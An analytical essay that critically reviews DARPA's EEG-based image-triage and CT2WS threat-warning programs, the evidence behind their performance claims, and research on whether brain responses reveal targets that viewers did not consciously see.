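The company then ran the trial with seven military image analysts, who each used both methods to look for missile sites. Mathan and colleagues found that the analysts covered 0.86 square kilometres a second with EEG and key presses combined, against 0.15 with the mapping software. The analysts also detected 96 per cent of the targets instead of 87, and averaged 3.9 false positives instead of 0.8. Only the increase in speed was statistically significant.

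This trial is the strongest published evidence from the program. The viewers were professionals, each served as their own comparison, and the false positives were few enough to check in a minute or so. The false positive count can't be compared with UCSD's 3,054, because Honeywell counted hotspots on a map and UCSD counted single clips. The trial did not include a version with key presses alone. An analyst who presses a key within a second of seeing a missile site has already narrowed its location to about ten tiles. Honeywell showed the tiles in their natural order, so those ten would mostly lie side by side on the map, and the analyst could zoom in there without any EEG. It is therefore unknown how much of the nearly sixfold gain came from the brain signal and how much came from cutting the image into tiles and showing them quickly.

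### Three rival systems and one large number

Three designs went on to compete. Seffers described them near the end of the program in *Brainwaves Boost Intelligence*. Teledyne combined EEG with eye tracking, Honeywell kept its mix of EEG and button presses, and Columbia, working with the company Neuromatters, kept its ranking by EEG.

Kruse's 2008 slides report improvements of 555, 640 and 1,696 per cent for three first-phase designs. Two of the designs were used to find helipads and one to find missile sites, at five or ten images a second. For the second phase, DARPA asked the teams to maintain a 300 per cent increase in throughput on realistic equipment, to find at least as many targets as an unaided analyst, and to do so for three complex kinds of target. This list set no limit on false alarms, a serious omission for a sorting system.

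The teams had also learned that unusual targets need more time. Kruse's slides list threshold viewing times of 35, 126 and 199 milliseconds for three example targets. At ten images a second, each image stays on screen for 100 milliseconds, which would be long enough for only the first target. The program could show images more slowly, but that would reduce the gain in speed.

Seffers reports that 12 Defense Department analysts tested the systems in the second phase, on images covering 225 to 300 square kilometres. They showed "a minimum of 600 percent improvement" over ordinary searching, a figure he attributes to program documentation. He gives no error rates or times. The targets were missile sites and urban helipads, the same types as in the first phase, although the second phase was supposed to add harder ones. The figure may therefore come from a test much like the earlier ones, or even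 include their results.

Other people close to the program gave lower figures. Todd Hughes, who managed it by then, told Seffers that the technology could "at least double" the rate at which analysts search terrain, and that nobody would know the precise gain until the final tests were evaluated. In 2012 Neuromatters claimed a 300 per cent increase in speed, according to The Kurzweil Library's *From bench to bunker* (2012), a summary of an article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. Doubling is a 100 per cent increase, so strictly a 300 per cent increase means four times the original speed and a 600 per cent increase means seven times, though people often use such figures to mean three and six times.

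The figures may differ partly because timing ended at different points in the process. Kruse's slides give the example of a 315-square-kilometre scene cut into 3,300 chips. A trained analyst would need an estimated 135 minutes to search it by hand, while viewing the chips at ten a second takes about ten minutes with breaks. Counting only viewing time, the system is more than 13 times as fast.

Reviewing the flagged chips adds to the total time. If the system flags 19 per cent of the chips, as in San Diego, and the analyst spends five seconds (an invented figure) on each, reviewing the 627 flagged chips takes 52 minutes. The whole job then takes 62 minutes, and the gain falls to a little over double. If the system flagged only 5 per cent, the review would take 14 minutes and the gain would be between five and six times. The same EEG system can therefore support Hughes's estimate or something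 near the 600 per cent, depending on how many false alarms it produces and whether the calculation includes the time to check them. Hughes's estimate of a doubling seems the safest of these figures to plan on.

### After the handover

By about 2011 the program was in its third and last phase. The three teams had installed their prototypes in an NGA test facility, where image analysts compared them with the traditional method. According to Seffers, the agency expected to need up to six months to analyse the results and would then decide which prototypes, "if any", to put into use.

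No public record of such a decision has come to light, nor has any account of analysts using one of the systems in their daily work. This doesn't prove that the NGA rejected them, since an intelligence agency need not disclose its software, and budget documents or internal records may contain more. But later accounts do not suggest that the systems succeeded. In 2015 an Army team was still developing a similar interface for image analysts, which Defense One's *Mind-reading computer could boost ISR image analysis* (2015) described as unlikely to enter use soon. The researchers had not yet dealt with jaw clenching, which disturbs the EEG, or with the effect of audio communications on the person wearing the cap. About seven years after the competition, Honeywell (2018) was still presenting its own system at a talk in Brno, reporting "multi-fold improvements" among professional analysts.

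By 2015, some of the interest had moved from helping analysts to training software. Lopez (2015) reported in *Researchers believe capturing, processing brainwaves will better enable Soldiers* that Army researchers hoped brain responses might one day make it easier to teach computers to spot threats in battlefield images.

The NGA now uses computer vision for the problem that the DARPA program was meant to solve. Lieutenant General Bredenkamp said in a statement to the House Armed Services Committee that the volume of data reaching the agency would more than triple by fiscal year 2032, and that its analysts use computer vision of the kind found in Maven, a military program that applies AI to imagery.

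DARPA selected HRL Laboratories, a research company, to develop a system that measures analysts' neural responses while they work with AI tools. The measurements are meant to help engineers judge whether a tool improves the analysis enough to justify the fatigue it causes. They are not used to find targets.

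## The Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System

While the analyst trials were under way, DARPA began a second program, the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS), which applied the same idea to guard duty. The system combined a wide-angle camera with software that picked out possible threats, and an operator in an EEG cap viewed these at about ten a second. In 2012 DARPA announced that the system had found 91 per cent of targets with only five false alarms an hour. These figures look far better than any from the analyst program.

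DARPA first described the idea in a planning workshop notice, *Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System* (2007), which called for "a breakthrough in soldier-portable visual threat warning devices". Amy Kruse, who also ran the analyst program, was one of the notice's two technical contacts. Her 2008 slides compare the planned device with the Army's M22 binoculars, which have a field of view of about nine degrees and, by her account, a range of one to two kilometres. The new device was to cover 120 degrees, find at least 98 per cent of targets, and detect a walking person at one kilometre, a parked vehicle at five and a moving vehicle at ten.

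At least two teams won contracts in 2008. Northrop Grumman (2008) announced a $6.7 million first phase for a helmet-based design called HORNET, in which the operator's brain responses would train the software to find what mattered to the mission. HRL Laboratories, which Boeing and General Motors own, led another team. According to Microwave Journal, HRL's first prototype covered 20 by 20 degrees, and the second phase was to widen that to 120 by 20. Its partners included Neuromatters, which worked with Columbia on image sorting. The 2012 results came from HRL's design.

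### From the camera to the brain signal

Suppose a man walks out of a line of trees 900 metres from the guard post. A 120-megapixel video camera on a tripod records him along with everything else in a 120-degree view, which the operator could not search unaided at any useful speed. In HRL's later patents, the image chips shown to an operator are typically 256 by 256 pixels. A single 120-megapixel frame contains about 1,830 chips of that size, and showing them all at ten a second would take about three minutes.

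Software therefore searches first. *System for surveillance by integrating radar with a panoramic staring sensor*, an HRL patent by Khosla, Huber and colleagues (2017), describes how this can work. The software compares each frame with a model of the normal background and scores each region by how much it differs. It draws a box around each differing region and makes a short clip from the frames before and after.

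A walking man and a branch moving in the wind both differ from the background. DARPA's 2012 announcement, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection*, gives a passing bird and a swaying branch as examples of events that can indicate a threat, presumably because a person may have disturbed them. Working out why a bird flew up is much harder than recognising a truck, and the operator has a tenth of a second for each picture.

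The chips that the software selects go to the operator. In *Optimal Rapid Serial Visual Presentation (RSVP) Spacing and Fusion*, a patent on DARPA-funded work, Khosla, Keegan and Martin (2016) use a linear discriminant, as Columbia's program does, to turn the EEG that follows each chip into a score. Chips that score above a threshold count as containing an item of interest.

Filtering the images beforehand makes the brain signal harder to read. The software removes most of the empty scenery, so targets become common in the stream and the P300 shrinks. Chips also come from the scene row by row, so three men walking together may appear in three consecutive chips, and an operator who notices the first is likely to miss the next. Shuffling the chips would separate the men, but an abrupt change between unlike pictures can itself produce a P300. The program described in *System for optimal rapid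 serial visual presentation (RSVP)* (Khosla, Huber and Bhattacharyya, 2014) therefore puts similar pictures next to each other.

Khosla and colleagues proposed several compromises. The program can sweep the scene two or three times, taking different chips on each pass, or place likely targets between unlikely ones. It can also remove from the fast stream the chips that the software rates as very likely targets. The tolerable rate of false positives sets the cut-off for removal, which suggests that the system accepts those chips as targets on the software's score alone. If so, it uses the operator's brain responses only for the doubtful cases.

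Movement needs separate treatment because a distant person may be easy to miss in a still picture but obvious once he moves. *Electroencephalographic detection of visual saliency of motion towards a practical brain-computer interface* (Weiden, Khosla and Keegan, 2012) studies how to tell from EEG whether movement in a video has caught the viewer's attention. In HRL's later method, software measures how surprising the motion in each chip is and labels the chip static or moving. The operator sees static chips as stills and moving chips as short videos, and a different program decodes the response to each type.

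Bhattacharyya, Khosla and Huber (2017), in *Optimized static and video EEG rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP) paradigm*, claimed perfect classification with this method over a range of display rates and video speeds. Their abstract reports an "azimuth value of 1", almost certainly a slip for A<sub>z</sub>, a common symbol for the AUC. A perfect score is much easier to reach with a small set of conspicuous targets, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would detect targets on a hillside a kilometre away.

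### Whether the operator looked again

Once the operator's brain has responded to the walking man, somebody could examine the picture to see whether he is carrying a rifle or a rake. DARPA claimed that the brain can detect a movement and produce a P300 even if the person "may not be consciously aware" of it. If that is right, this examination matters more, because the operator may have had no earlier chance to judge the image.

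The primary sources do not establish that a person reviewed the images again after the EEG had flagged them. DARPA's announcement describes the process only up to the point where the computer uses brain signals to identify the significant images. The "operator review" it mentions is the operator's viewing of images selected by the software, at ten a second. Kruse likewise writes that the system presents objects to the operator "for discrimination", and in her diagram the EEG sorts them into targets and non-targets.

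Khosla and colleagues call the EEG score "the final score". They add that the program can list the flagged regions with the highest scores first. A ranked list is mainly useful to someone who will look through it, but they do not describe anyone doing so. HRL's radar patent comes closer, because its design sends clips to a screen "for user analysis" and lets the user jump from a recorded clip to the object's current position. However, those clips come straight from the software or the radar, and the patent's claims include no EEG step. The patent shows that HRL designed a way for a person to examine a detection at leisure, but not that images flagged by EEG were sent to that screen.

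Two press accounts describe a second look at the images. Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* describes images highlighted for further review. The Verge Today's *Darpa brainwave threat detection*, a copy of a news report, describes the system returning them to the operator to consider "in full". Both accounts draw on DARPA's announcement, which does not mention this step, so they are weak evidence for it.

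A person probably still checked the alerts. DARPA and HRL describe a warning device with no link to a weapon, and soldiers normally check the warnings they receive. Five false alarms an hour would leave about twelve minutes to check each one. Most likely, the brain response confirmed the software's proposal and raised an alert, and a person then decided what the alert meant. But if so, the developers did not document the stage that involved most of the human judgment, and an engineer could remove that stage without contradicting any of their descriptions.

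### What the 2012 figures count

According to DARPA's announcement, the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. Adding an operator in an EEG cap, still without radar, reduced that to five, "out of a total of 2,304 target events per hour", and the system recognised 91 per cent of targets.

If the 2,304 events were real threats, one would have appeared every 1.6 seconds. The arithmetic points to another reading:

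$$\frac{810}{2304} \approx 35.2\% \qquad\qquad \frac{5}{2304} \approx 0.2\%$$

MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) reports the same false-alarm rates, 35 per cent for the software alone and 0.2 per cent for the full system. DARPA did not define "target events", but since a false-alarm rate is a share of non-targets, the 2,304 events were probably candidate images, nearly all of them harmless.

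The software probably scored 2,304 possible events an hour and, used alone, would have wrongly reported 810 of them as threats. If it had reported all 2,304 as threats and only 810 were false, the other 1,494 would have to be real, which seems unlikely.

DARPA did not say how many real threats appeared per hour, so nobody can calculate what share of the alarms were correct. If ten threats an hour appeared in the tests, the system would have found about nine and raised five false alarms, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would have been correct. At a quiet post with one real threat a day, the same system would raise 120 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The software alone would raise far more false alarms, 19,440 a day.

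The announcement also gives no separate miss rate for the EEG. If a target counted as found only when the software had selected it and the EEG had then confirmed it, the two rates multiply:

$$h_{\text{software}} \times h_{\text{EEG}} = 0.91$$

The software might have selected 95 per cent of the targets and the EEG confirmed 96 per cent of those, or these rates might be reversed. Neither rate can be below 91 per cent. If the operator saw the software's 810 false alarms and the EEG stage passed only five, that stage had a false-alarm rate of about 0.6 per cent.

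A hit rate of at least 91 per cent with so few false alarms is very unusual for single EEG responses. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves, as is usually assumed, it requires an AUC above 0.99. Columbia's best method had an AUC of 0.91 in the university's later test.

The system could have achieved this result in several ways. A man crossing a field stays in view for minutes, so the program could have shown him repeatedly and averaged the responses. Under the same bell-curve assumption, averaging four independent responses would raise a classifier's AUC from 0.91 to roughly the required level. The software's own scores may have settled the easy cases, as in HRL's patent, or the operator may also have pressed a button, as the analysts did in San Diego. DARPA did not say which of these methods it used, if any. The 0.2 per cent is best read as a result for the whole system, rather than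 one to expect from a single brain response to one picture.

### Binoculars and radar

Even by DARPA's figures, the system fell short of the original goal of 98 per cent detection. In one place, the announcement gives the detection rate as "up to" 91 per cent, which could mean that 91 was the best result rather than the average. Adding a commercial radar, the Cerberus Scout, raised detection to 100 per cent. But DARPA had presented the system as help for soldiers without advanced radar, and it did not report how many targets the radar found by itself or how many false alarms occurred with the radar added. The false alarm figures of 810 and five both apply to the system without radar.

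DARPA put the miss rate of existing binoculars, cameras and portable radars at "47 percent or greater", which means they find at most 53 per cent of targets. MIT Technology Review reversed the figure and reported that people detect only 47 per cent. DARPA's announcement does not say who missed those targets or whether they were watching the same scenes, so subtracting 53 from 91 does not measure what the new system added. HRL Laboratories' *HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System* (2011) claims that the system beat expert binocular users in field tests in desert and tropical conditions. Such a direct comparison could measure the improvement, but HRL published no scores with the claim.

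### Recorded scenes and a missing button

DARPA listed field tests at Yuma Proving Ground in the Arizona desert, in Hawaii, and at Camp Roberts in California. According to Kruse, the program had recorded 187 hours of daytime footage and 27 hours of nighttime footage in Yuma and Hawaii by November 2008. MIT Technology Review describes the test as a simulation in which "a participant" reviewed footage from military test sites. The camera may well have worked in the field while the brain-signal results came from recorded footage, so the list of field tests does not establish that operators wore EEG caps on site.

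Recorded footage is a fair test of the software because it includes the haze and moving leaves that cause false alarms. It is a weaker test of the EEG because the operator can sit still in a quiet room, unlike a sentry.

DARPA did not state how many people wore the cap or for how long, so the published result could have come from a single practised volunteer in one good hour. Devi Parikh, a computer scientist at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, told MIT Technology Review that P300 signals may vary enough to require training or personalised processing, which would make the system harder to use widely. She also liked that it used human vision without requiring people to do any "work". But searching ten pictures a second for a threat is surely work, and HRL planned to measure and reduce the operator's workload in the last phase. DARPA then announced that the system reduced the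 workload, but did not publish a measurement.

The most useful missing result is how well the same operator would have done on the same images using a button instead of EEG. At 810 false alarms an hour, the software produces one about every four and a half seconds, so a person could look at each and press a key if it mattered. Even if she had to check all 2,304 candidates in an hour, she would have about a second and a half for each.

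The benefit of the EEG here is that it saves the operator time. Viewing each hour's 810 chips takes 81 seconds at ten a second, while checking them by hand at one a second would take thirteen and a half minutes. The difference would matter to a sentry with other duties. Newer vision software might narrow this difference by discarding more false alarms before anyone sees them.

The fast display may also delay the warning. If candidates arrive every four and a half seconds, the system has to collect them before it can show them at ten a second. Gathering 50 takes nearly four minutes, long enough for a man walking at an ordinary pace to cover about 300 metres. The system could avoid the wait by mixing in filler images, as Columbia did, but the operator would then spend much longer watching. The device is meant to give soldiers more time, so it is strange that DARPA did not report how long the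 system took to issue a warning after a threat appeared.

### After the transfer to the Army

DARPA gave Army officials a final demonstration at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and announced that the technology was moving to the Army's Night Vision Lab. HRL Laboratories' *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)* (2011, evidently a misprint for 2012) confirms the transfer.

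The system appeared in public again the following spring. HRL Laboratories' *CT2WS Threat Detection Technology Does a 360* (2013) describes a demonstration on 1 May during an Army base-protection exercise at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia. HRL had replaced the 120-degree camera with a rugged, waterproof 360-degree sensor linked to the operator's EEG headgear. The company claimed a range of up to ten kilometres with "few false alarms", but did not give a false-alarm rate.

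The later public records are technical documents, namely the patent applications that HRL filed in 2014 and the 2017 paper on motion. No published account shows the Army issuing the system to soldiers, although the laboratory could have reused parts of it without an announcement. The radar patent, which HRL filed in September 2014, suggests one way the work could have continued. Its design keeps the panoramic camera and the software, adds radar, and has a person examine the clips on a screen. A guard post could use that design without anyone wearing an EEG cap.

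## The airplane experiment: targets that viewers missed and the classifier found

Evidence for DARPA's claim that the brain can register a threat without the operator knowing it would be a brain response to a target that was on the screen but that the viewer reported as absent. In 2008, Nima Bigdely-Shamlo, Andrey Vankov, Rey Ramirez and Scott Makeig published an experiment, conducted at the University of California, San Diego, that included several hundred cases in which a viewer missed a target. The experiment used a system that their laboratory had first developed for DARPA's analyst program. Their classifier detected airplanes fairly well even in bursts of images in which the viewer had reported no airplane.

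### One airplane in 49 clips

Eight volunteers from the university, aged 19 to 29, watched satellite clips of London at 12 a second, in bursts of 49 that lasted 4.1 seconds. The researchers pasted one small airplane into 60 per cent of the bursts. The airplane could appear at any angle, but never within half a second of the start or end of a burst. After each burst a cue appeared, and the viewer pressed one of two buttons to say whether there had been an airplane. A session had 504 bursts and about 290 airplanes. Viewers found out whether their answers were correct during the training session, but not during the later test session.

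The classifier worked differently from Columbia's. Each electrode picks up a mixture of activity from many parts of the brain and from the eyes and muscles. A method called independent component analysis separated the recordings into about 128 sources that varied independently. The program examined each source for 800 milliseconds after every clip. It kept the 100 most informative features of the waveforms and the 100 most informative features of the brain rhythms, calculated the probability that the clip contained a target from each set, and multiplied the two probabilities.

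The median AUC was 0.97 when a classifier was trained on one part of a session and tested on the rest. It was 0.87 (the researchers also give 0.88) when a classifier from the training session ran live in the test session. For the test bursts in which the viewer missed the airplane, the median was still 0.83. Unlike in the analyst trial, the viewers' answers were not used in the scores, so they could not inflate these figures.

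| Participant | Airplanes missed, of about 290 | AUC, reported airplanes | AUC, missed airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, first test | 93 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 10, second test | 153 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 19 | 15 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 155 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 21 | 192 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 22 | 48 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 23 | 39 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 90 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The researchers report that six of eight participants showed the effect. These were actually six of eight test sessions, from five of seven people, because one volunteer took the test twice and another never took it. The two exceptions, participants 19 and 25, are weak evidence against the effect. Participant 19 missed only 15 airplanes, too few for a reliable estimate, and the classifier hardly worked for participant 25 even when they reported the airplane.

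Button presses and eye movements probably don't explain the classifier's results. Viewers waited for the cue before pressing, so the classifier can't have been detecting the press, and leaving out the sources related to eye movements lowered the AUC by less than 1 per cent. The researchers concluded that the EEG often contained a signature "consistent with brain target detection" when the viewer did not report the target. This doesn't show that viewers were unaware of the airplanes they missed, since a person can fail to report an airplane for several other reasons.

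### Why a viewer might answer no

The explanation that best suits DARPA's claim is that the viewer never consciously saw the airplane, but her visual system would have responded to its shape and the classifier would have learned to recognise that response. This is possible, especially as the one participant whose waveforms the researchers show already had large differences between responses to airplane and non-airplane clips 180 milliseconds after the clip appeared. But not every experiment finds a strong late response to something a person missed. *Detection of Near-Threshold Sounds is Independent of EEG Phase* reports that when people listened for very faint sounds, a late positive wave, probably the P300, followed only the sounds they detected. Researchers dispute whether the P300 requires awareness, and the masking experiments address that question.

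The viewer may instead have seen the airplane and forgotten it, since up to 3.6 seconds and 42 more clips could follow it before the burst ended. Brouwer, Hogervorst and colleagues (2017) tested forgetting more directly in *EEG and Eye Tracking Signatures of Target Encoding during Structured Visual Search*, though not with rapid image streams. Their 21 participants looked at 15 places on a screen for about a second each and afterwards marked the places that had shown a fault code. When they also had to do mental arithmetic, they remembered 73 per cent of the faults instead of 96. Brain responses to forgotten and remembered faults looked alike, and a classifier could barely tell them apart, with 52 per cent correct where guessing gives 50.

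This result supports forgetting as an explanation, but less strongly than it first appears, because nearly all the misses came from the arithmetic condition. In that condition, the classifier separated faults from harmless codes with only 59 per cent accuracy. If the EEG barely separates targets from non-targets, it is not surprising that it can't separate two sets of targets. Brouwer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dias and colleagues in which people probably failed to identify the target at all. In that experiment, the response to a missed target looked like the response to a non-target.

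A viewer may also have half-seen something and decided that it was too uncertain to report. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, separates a person's sensitivity (how well the evidence distinguishes targets from non-targets) from her criterion (how much evidence she requires before saying yes). A viewer with a strict criterion will fail to report many airplanes that her brain has registered reasonably well. Participant 21, who missed about two-thirds of the airplanes while the classifier reached an AUC of 0.84 on them, could well have been such a viewer. In all eight sessions, the AUC was lower for missed airplanes than for reported ones, as expected if the missed ones left weaker evidence.

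Ries, Gibson and colleagues (2014) found something similar in *Progress Toward Adaptive Integration and Optimization of Automated and Neural Processing Systems*, a study for the US Army. Thirteen people looked for an armed soldier in video-game scenes shown at five images a second. The classifier's average score for a picture was higher when more people spotted the soldier in it, so hard targets tend to evoke weaker responses. But these scores were averaged over viewers, so a picture with a middling score may have evoked a middling response in everyone, which would be half-seeing, or a full response in half the viewers and none in the others.

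The dullest explanation is that the viewer pressed the wrong button. This must have happened sometimes, but it can't account for the whole result. The AUC for a group of targets is the average over those targets, so one can estimate how many slips it would take. Suppose a slip left an ordinary brain response, with the median AUC of 0.88 for reported airplanes, and a genuine miss left none, with an AUC of 0.5. If s is the share of misses that were slips, then

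$$0.88s + 0.5(1-s) = 0.83$$

and s is about 0.87. Viewers missed 785 airplanes over the eight sessions, so about 680 of those would have to be slips, or nearly three in every ten airplanes shown. People don't press the wrong one of two buttons that often. Somebody who confused the buttons for part of a session could have produced many errors at once, with no feedback to correct her, but then she would also have answered yes to many empty bursts. Anyone can check this, because HeadIT has released the recordings for unrestricted use.

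Forgetting would likewise have to explain most of the misses if forgotten airplanes evoked a normal response and the other missed airplanes evoked none. Half-seeing could explain the results without dividing the misses this way, since every missed airplane could have evoked a slightly weaker response. The misses were most likely a mixture, mostly of airplanes that viewers glimpsed but doubted and airplanes that they saw but forgot. Some airplanes may have gone completely unseen, but the results can be explained without assuming so.

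### What a better question would reveal

Asking viewers how confident they were would separate some of these explanations. Someone who half-saw an airplane should give an unsure "no", and someone who answered "no" by mistake should say she had meant "yes". Ratings at the end of the burst would not distinguish an airplane the viewer never saw from one she saw and forgot, because in both cases she could be quite sure there was none.

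To tell forgetting from unconscious detection, the experimenter has to question viewers sooner. The program could stop some bursts shortly after the airplane appears, and stop bursts without an airplane at the same point. *Auditory guidance of eye movements toward threat-related images*, an experiment on pictures hidden from awareness, used suitable questions. Participants guessed where the picture had been and what it showed, then rated how clearly they had seen it on a four-step scale from "not seen at all" to "very clear". If viewers reported clear airplanes when asked at once but not when asked three seconds later, they had been forgetting the airplanes. If the classifier still responded to airplanes that viewers rated as not seen at all, unconscious detection would be a much better explanation.

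Stopping the stream has a drawback, because the sudden change of screen evokes its own brain response. The San Diego classifier used 800 milliseconds of EEG after each clip, so the interruption and the question would have to come after that, by which time nine more clips would have appeared.

Later work on rapid image streams covers parts of this design. In *EEG Dataset for RSVP and P300 Speller Brain-Computer Interfaces*, participants had five seconds after each stream of 21 letters to type the one green letter. Typing the letter tests what they saw more strictly than a yes-or-no answer, but they still responded only after the stream ended. *EEG-Based Target Detection Using an RSVP Paradigm* used five levels of target concealment. That could show how the signal fades as targets become harder to see, but finding out what each viewer was aware of would also require her own account of each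 target.

The existing San Diego recordings could also help explain why viewers missed airplanes. If forgetting caused many of the misses, viewers should have missed more of the airplanes that came early in a burst than of those that came late. An airplane's position in the burst should matter less if viewers were rejecting doubtful glimpses.

### The attentional blink

Rapid displays cause another kind of miss when two targets come close together. In an example from *Visual attention*, a viewer can easily spot a T in a fast stream of letters. If she must look for both a T and an X, she often misses the second one when it follows the first by 200 to 600 milliseconds. Psychologists call this the attentional blink, although the eyes stay open. *How humans search for targets through time* (Dux and Marois, 2009) puts the gap at 200 to 500 milliseconds. People usually notice the second target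 if it comes immediately after the first.

At ten images a second, viewers are at risk of missing a second target that appears two to five images after the first, so shuffling the images makes them less likely to miss targets that lie close together on the ground. If two targets fall at random among 50 images, the chance that they land two to five places apart is about 15 per cent. The chance that this happens in both of two separately shuffled passes is about 2 per cent, but the second pass doubles the viewing time.

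Telling viewers to say yes whenever they suspect a target would not solve the problem. Halder, Raya and Sridharan (2025), in *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink*, showed 24 people ten patterns a second, with a second target that was sometimes absent. When the gap between targets was short, viewers were about 9 percentage points less accurate at detecting whether the second had appeared and 13.5 points less accurate at identifying its orientation. The attentional blink had reduced their sensitivity but left their criterion for saying yes unchanged.

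EEG might catch some targets that a viewer misses during an attentional blink, but the signal that classifiers rely on also weakens. *Attention Increases the Temporal Precision of Conscious Perception* cites evidence that the brain processes such targets quite extensively, although they don't reach the final stage of conscious perception. However, Halder and colleagues found that the P3 wave shrank as detection fell. *Toward improving the visual stimulus meaning for increasing the P300 detection* (2016), a paper on brain-controlled typing, cites evidence that classification falls nearly to chance when targets are about 200 milliseconds apart.

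The attentional blink probably did not cause most of the misses, because no burst had more than one airplane. A roof or a van that the viewer briefly mistook for an airplane could have triggered a blink. The brain response to the real airplane would then probably have been weak, but the classifier's success on the missed airplanes suggests that many of the responses were fairly strong.

### When the signal and the answer disagree

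In a missed burst, the brain signal indicates an airplane but the person reports none. A system that records both needs a rule for which to use. The San Diego laboratory's analyst system used the person's answer, so a "no" erased every score in the burst.

Despite the AUC of 0.83, this was probably a sound choice for a search. On average, about eight of the other clips in a missed burst would outscore the airplane. The empty bursts are a bigger problem, since the system can't know which "no" answers are mistakes. Suppose a designer lets the signal overrule the viewer but accepts a false flag in only one empty burst in ten. The program scored 47 clips in each burst, leaving out the last two, so the false-alarm rate f for a single clip must satisfy

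$$(1-f)^{47} = 0.9$$

which makes f about 0.2 per cent. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 0.83 would then flag only about 7 per cent of the missed airplanes. Accepting more false flags would recover more of them, at the price of overruling more correct answers.

A third possibility is to show the viewer the picture again. Ries and colleagues did this in a simulated patrol, where the program showed viewers the three highest-scoring pictures from each search again so they could confirm the target. At five images a second, 14 participants found the target in about 14 seconds on average, compared with 38 seconds when they searched with a movable camera, with no significant difference in accuracy. A second look lets viewers correct a slip, recall something they forgot or check something they glimpsed but weren't sure about, but it also takes time, which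 the designers of neural triggers want to save.

The rule for choosing which pictures to return also matters. Marathe, Ries and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance*, simulated a system that passed a picture to a person when the classifier's score was close to the threshold. They assumed that the person, given unlimited time, would always label it correctly. This rule catches pictures the classifier is unsure about, but it would not return a picture that evoked a strong EEG response, even if the viewer's own answer contradicted that response. A system meant to respect the viewer's judgment would have to treat the contradiction as a reason to stop.

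When a viewer answers "no" and the classifier reports a target, either may be right. The San Diego researchers knew that every "no" in a missed burst was wrong because they had planted the airplanes. Marathe and colleagues also showed their viewers unarmed people among the armed ones they were looking for. The unarmed people evoked brain responses between those to armed people and those to empty streets, and the classifier often made mistakes. An operator who notices a man, suspects a rifle and then recognises a rake may produce much the same conflict as a viewer who missed an airplane, but her "no" is correct and reflects a closer look that the brain signal cannot capture.

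## The masking experiments: does the P300 come before, with or after awareness?

Missed airplanes are weak evidence about awareness, because viewers miss them for many reasons. Masking experiments give researchers more control over whether a viewer sees a picture. A second image, the mask, follows the picture. If the delay is short enough, the viewer cannot see the picture, but if it is slightly longer, they can. Researchers can then check whether the unseen pictures evoke a P300, as one would expect if the brain finds targets without the viewer's awareness.

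The developers made confident claims on this point with little evidence. In the talk that *Mind Meld for Sat Sort* quotes, Amy Kruse cited only "preliminary research" for her claim that the brain "registers the discovery long before" the analyst becomes aware of it. Her figures in that talk and in her 2008 slides compare the brain signal with the analyst's response. They don't measure when the analyst became aware of the target, which could have been well before the button press.

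*Advancing Information Superiority Through Applied Neuroscience* (Vogelstein, 2013), an overview of work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, called the P300 a product of preconscious processing. It gave this as the reason the wave appears without any physical response, and when images are shown at rates of up to 50 a second. But a response without movement need not be preconscious, since people can watch a whole film, fully aware of it, without moving.

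### Four claims in one word

"Preconscious" can cover four claims about the brain response:

- It comes earlier than the button press.
- It comes earlier than awareness of the target.
- It can occur without the viewer ever becoming aware of the target.
- It can occur without endorsement, meaning that the viewer has not consciously accepted it as her own decision, with the chance to reject it.

Only the claim about the button press is clear. In the squeeze-switch game, the P300 peaked about a tenth of a second before the hand moved. Even so, the program's answer may come later than the press. Kruse gives 550 milliseconds for the button press. San Diego's classifier used 800 milliseconds of EEG after each clip and Honeywell's used a full second, so a viewer who pressed at 550 milliseconds would have answered before either program produced a score.

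The P300 could come before awareness but never occur without it. For example, it might always start a tenth of a second before the viewer becomes aware of a target, yet never occur when she fails to see the target. An experimenter can show that the P300 occurs without awareness by recording one in response to a picture the viewer never consciously sees. Showing that it comes before awareness requires measuring when the viewer becomes aware of the target, and a button press can't give that time because the movement also takes time.

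Endorsement is separate from awareness, since a person can be fully aware of a man in a field without having decided anything about him. Vogelstein's account allows little time for that decision. He estimated that an analyst needs a second or two to sort a picture by hand and that visual processing takes a few hundred milliseconds of this. He called the rest wasted time from an information-processing perspective. Some of it is spent on movement, but an analyst may also use it to look again or change her mind.

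### The P300 as a sign of becoming aware

Global workspace theory, which the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed with colleagues, gives the P300 a very different role. According to the theory, many parts of the brain analyse a picture without the viewer being aware of it. She becomes aware of it when a network of neurons with long-range connections takes up the information and broadcasts it, making it available for memory, speech and action. Dehaene calls this sudden change ignition.

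The workspace theory predicts that ignition occurs roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds after a picture appears, according to *Neural activity linked with visual awareness and task-relevance* (Kyroudis, 2018), an undergraduate thesis from Reed College. Theories that locate awareness in the brain's sensory areas predict that it arises earlier, at roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds. The P3b, the part of the P300 tied to the task, falls within the later period, so supporters of the workspace theory proposed it as a signature of consciousness.

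Some of their evidence came from masked digits. In *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture from his 2025–26 course at the Collège de France, Dehaene presents an experiment in which a digit appeared for 16 milliseconds and masking letters followed after a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds. As the delay rose in even steps, the share of digits that viewers saw stayed low at first and then climbed steeply. The P3 jumped where the digits became visible, as a response linked to awareness should. A response that merely followed the strength of the picture should have grown steadily with the delay.

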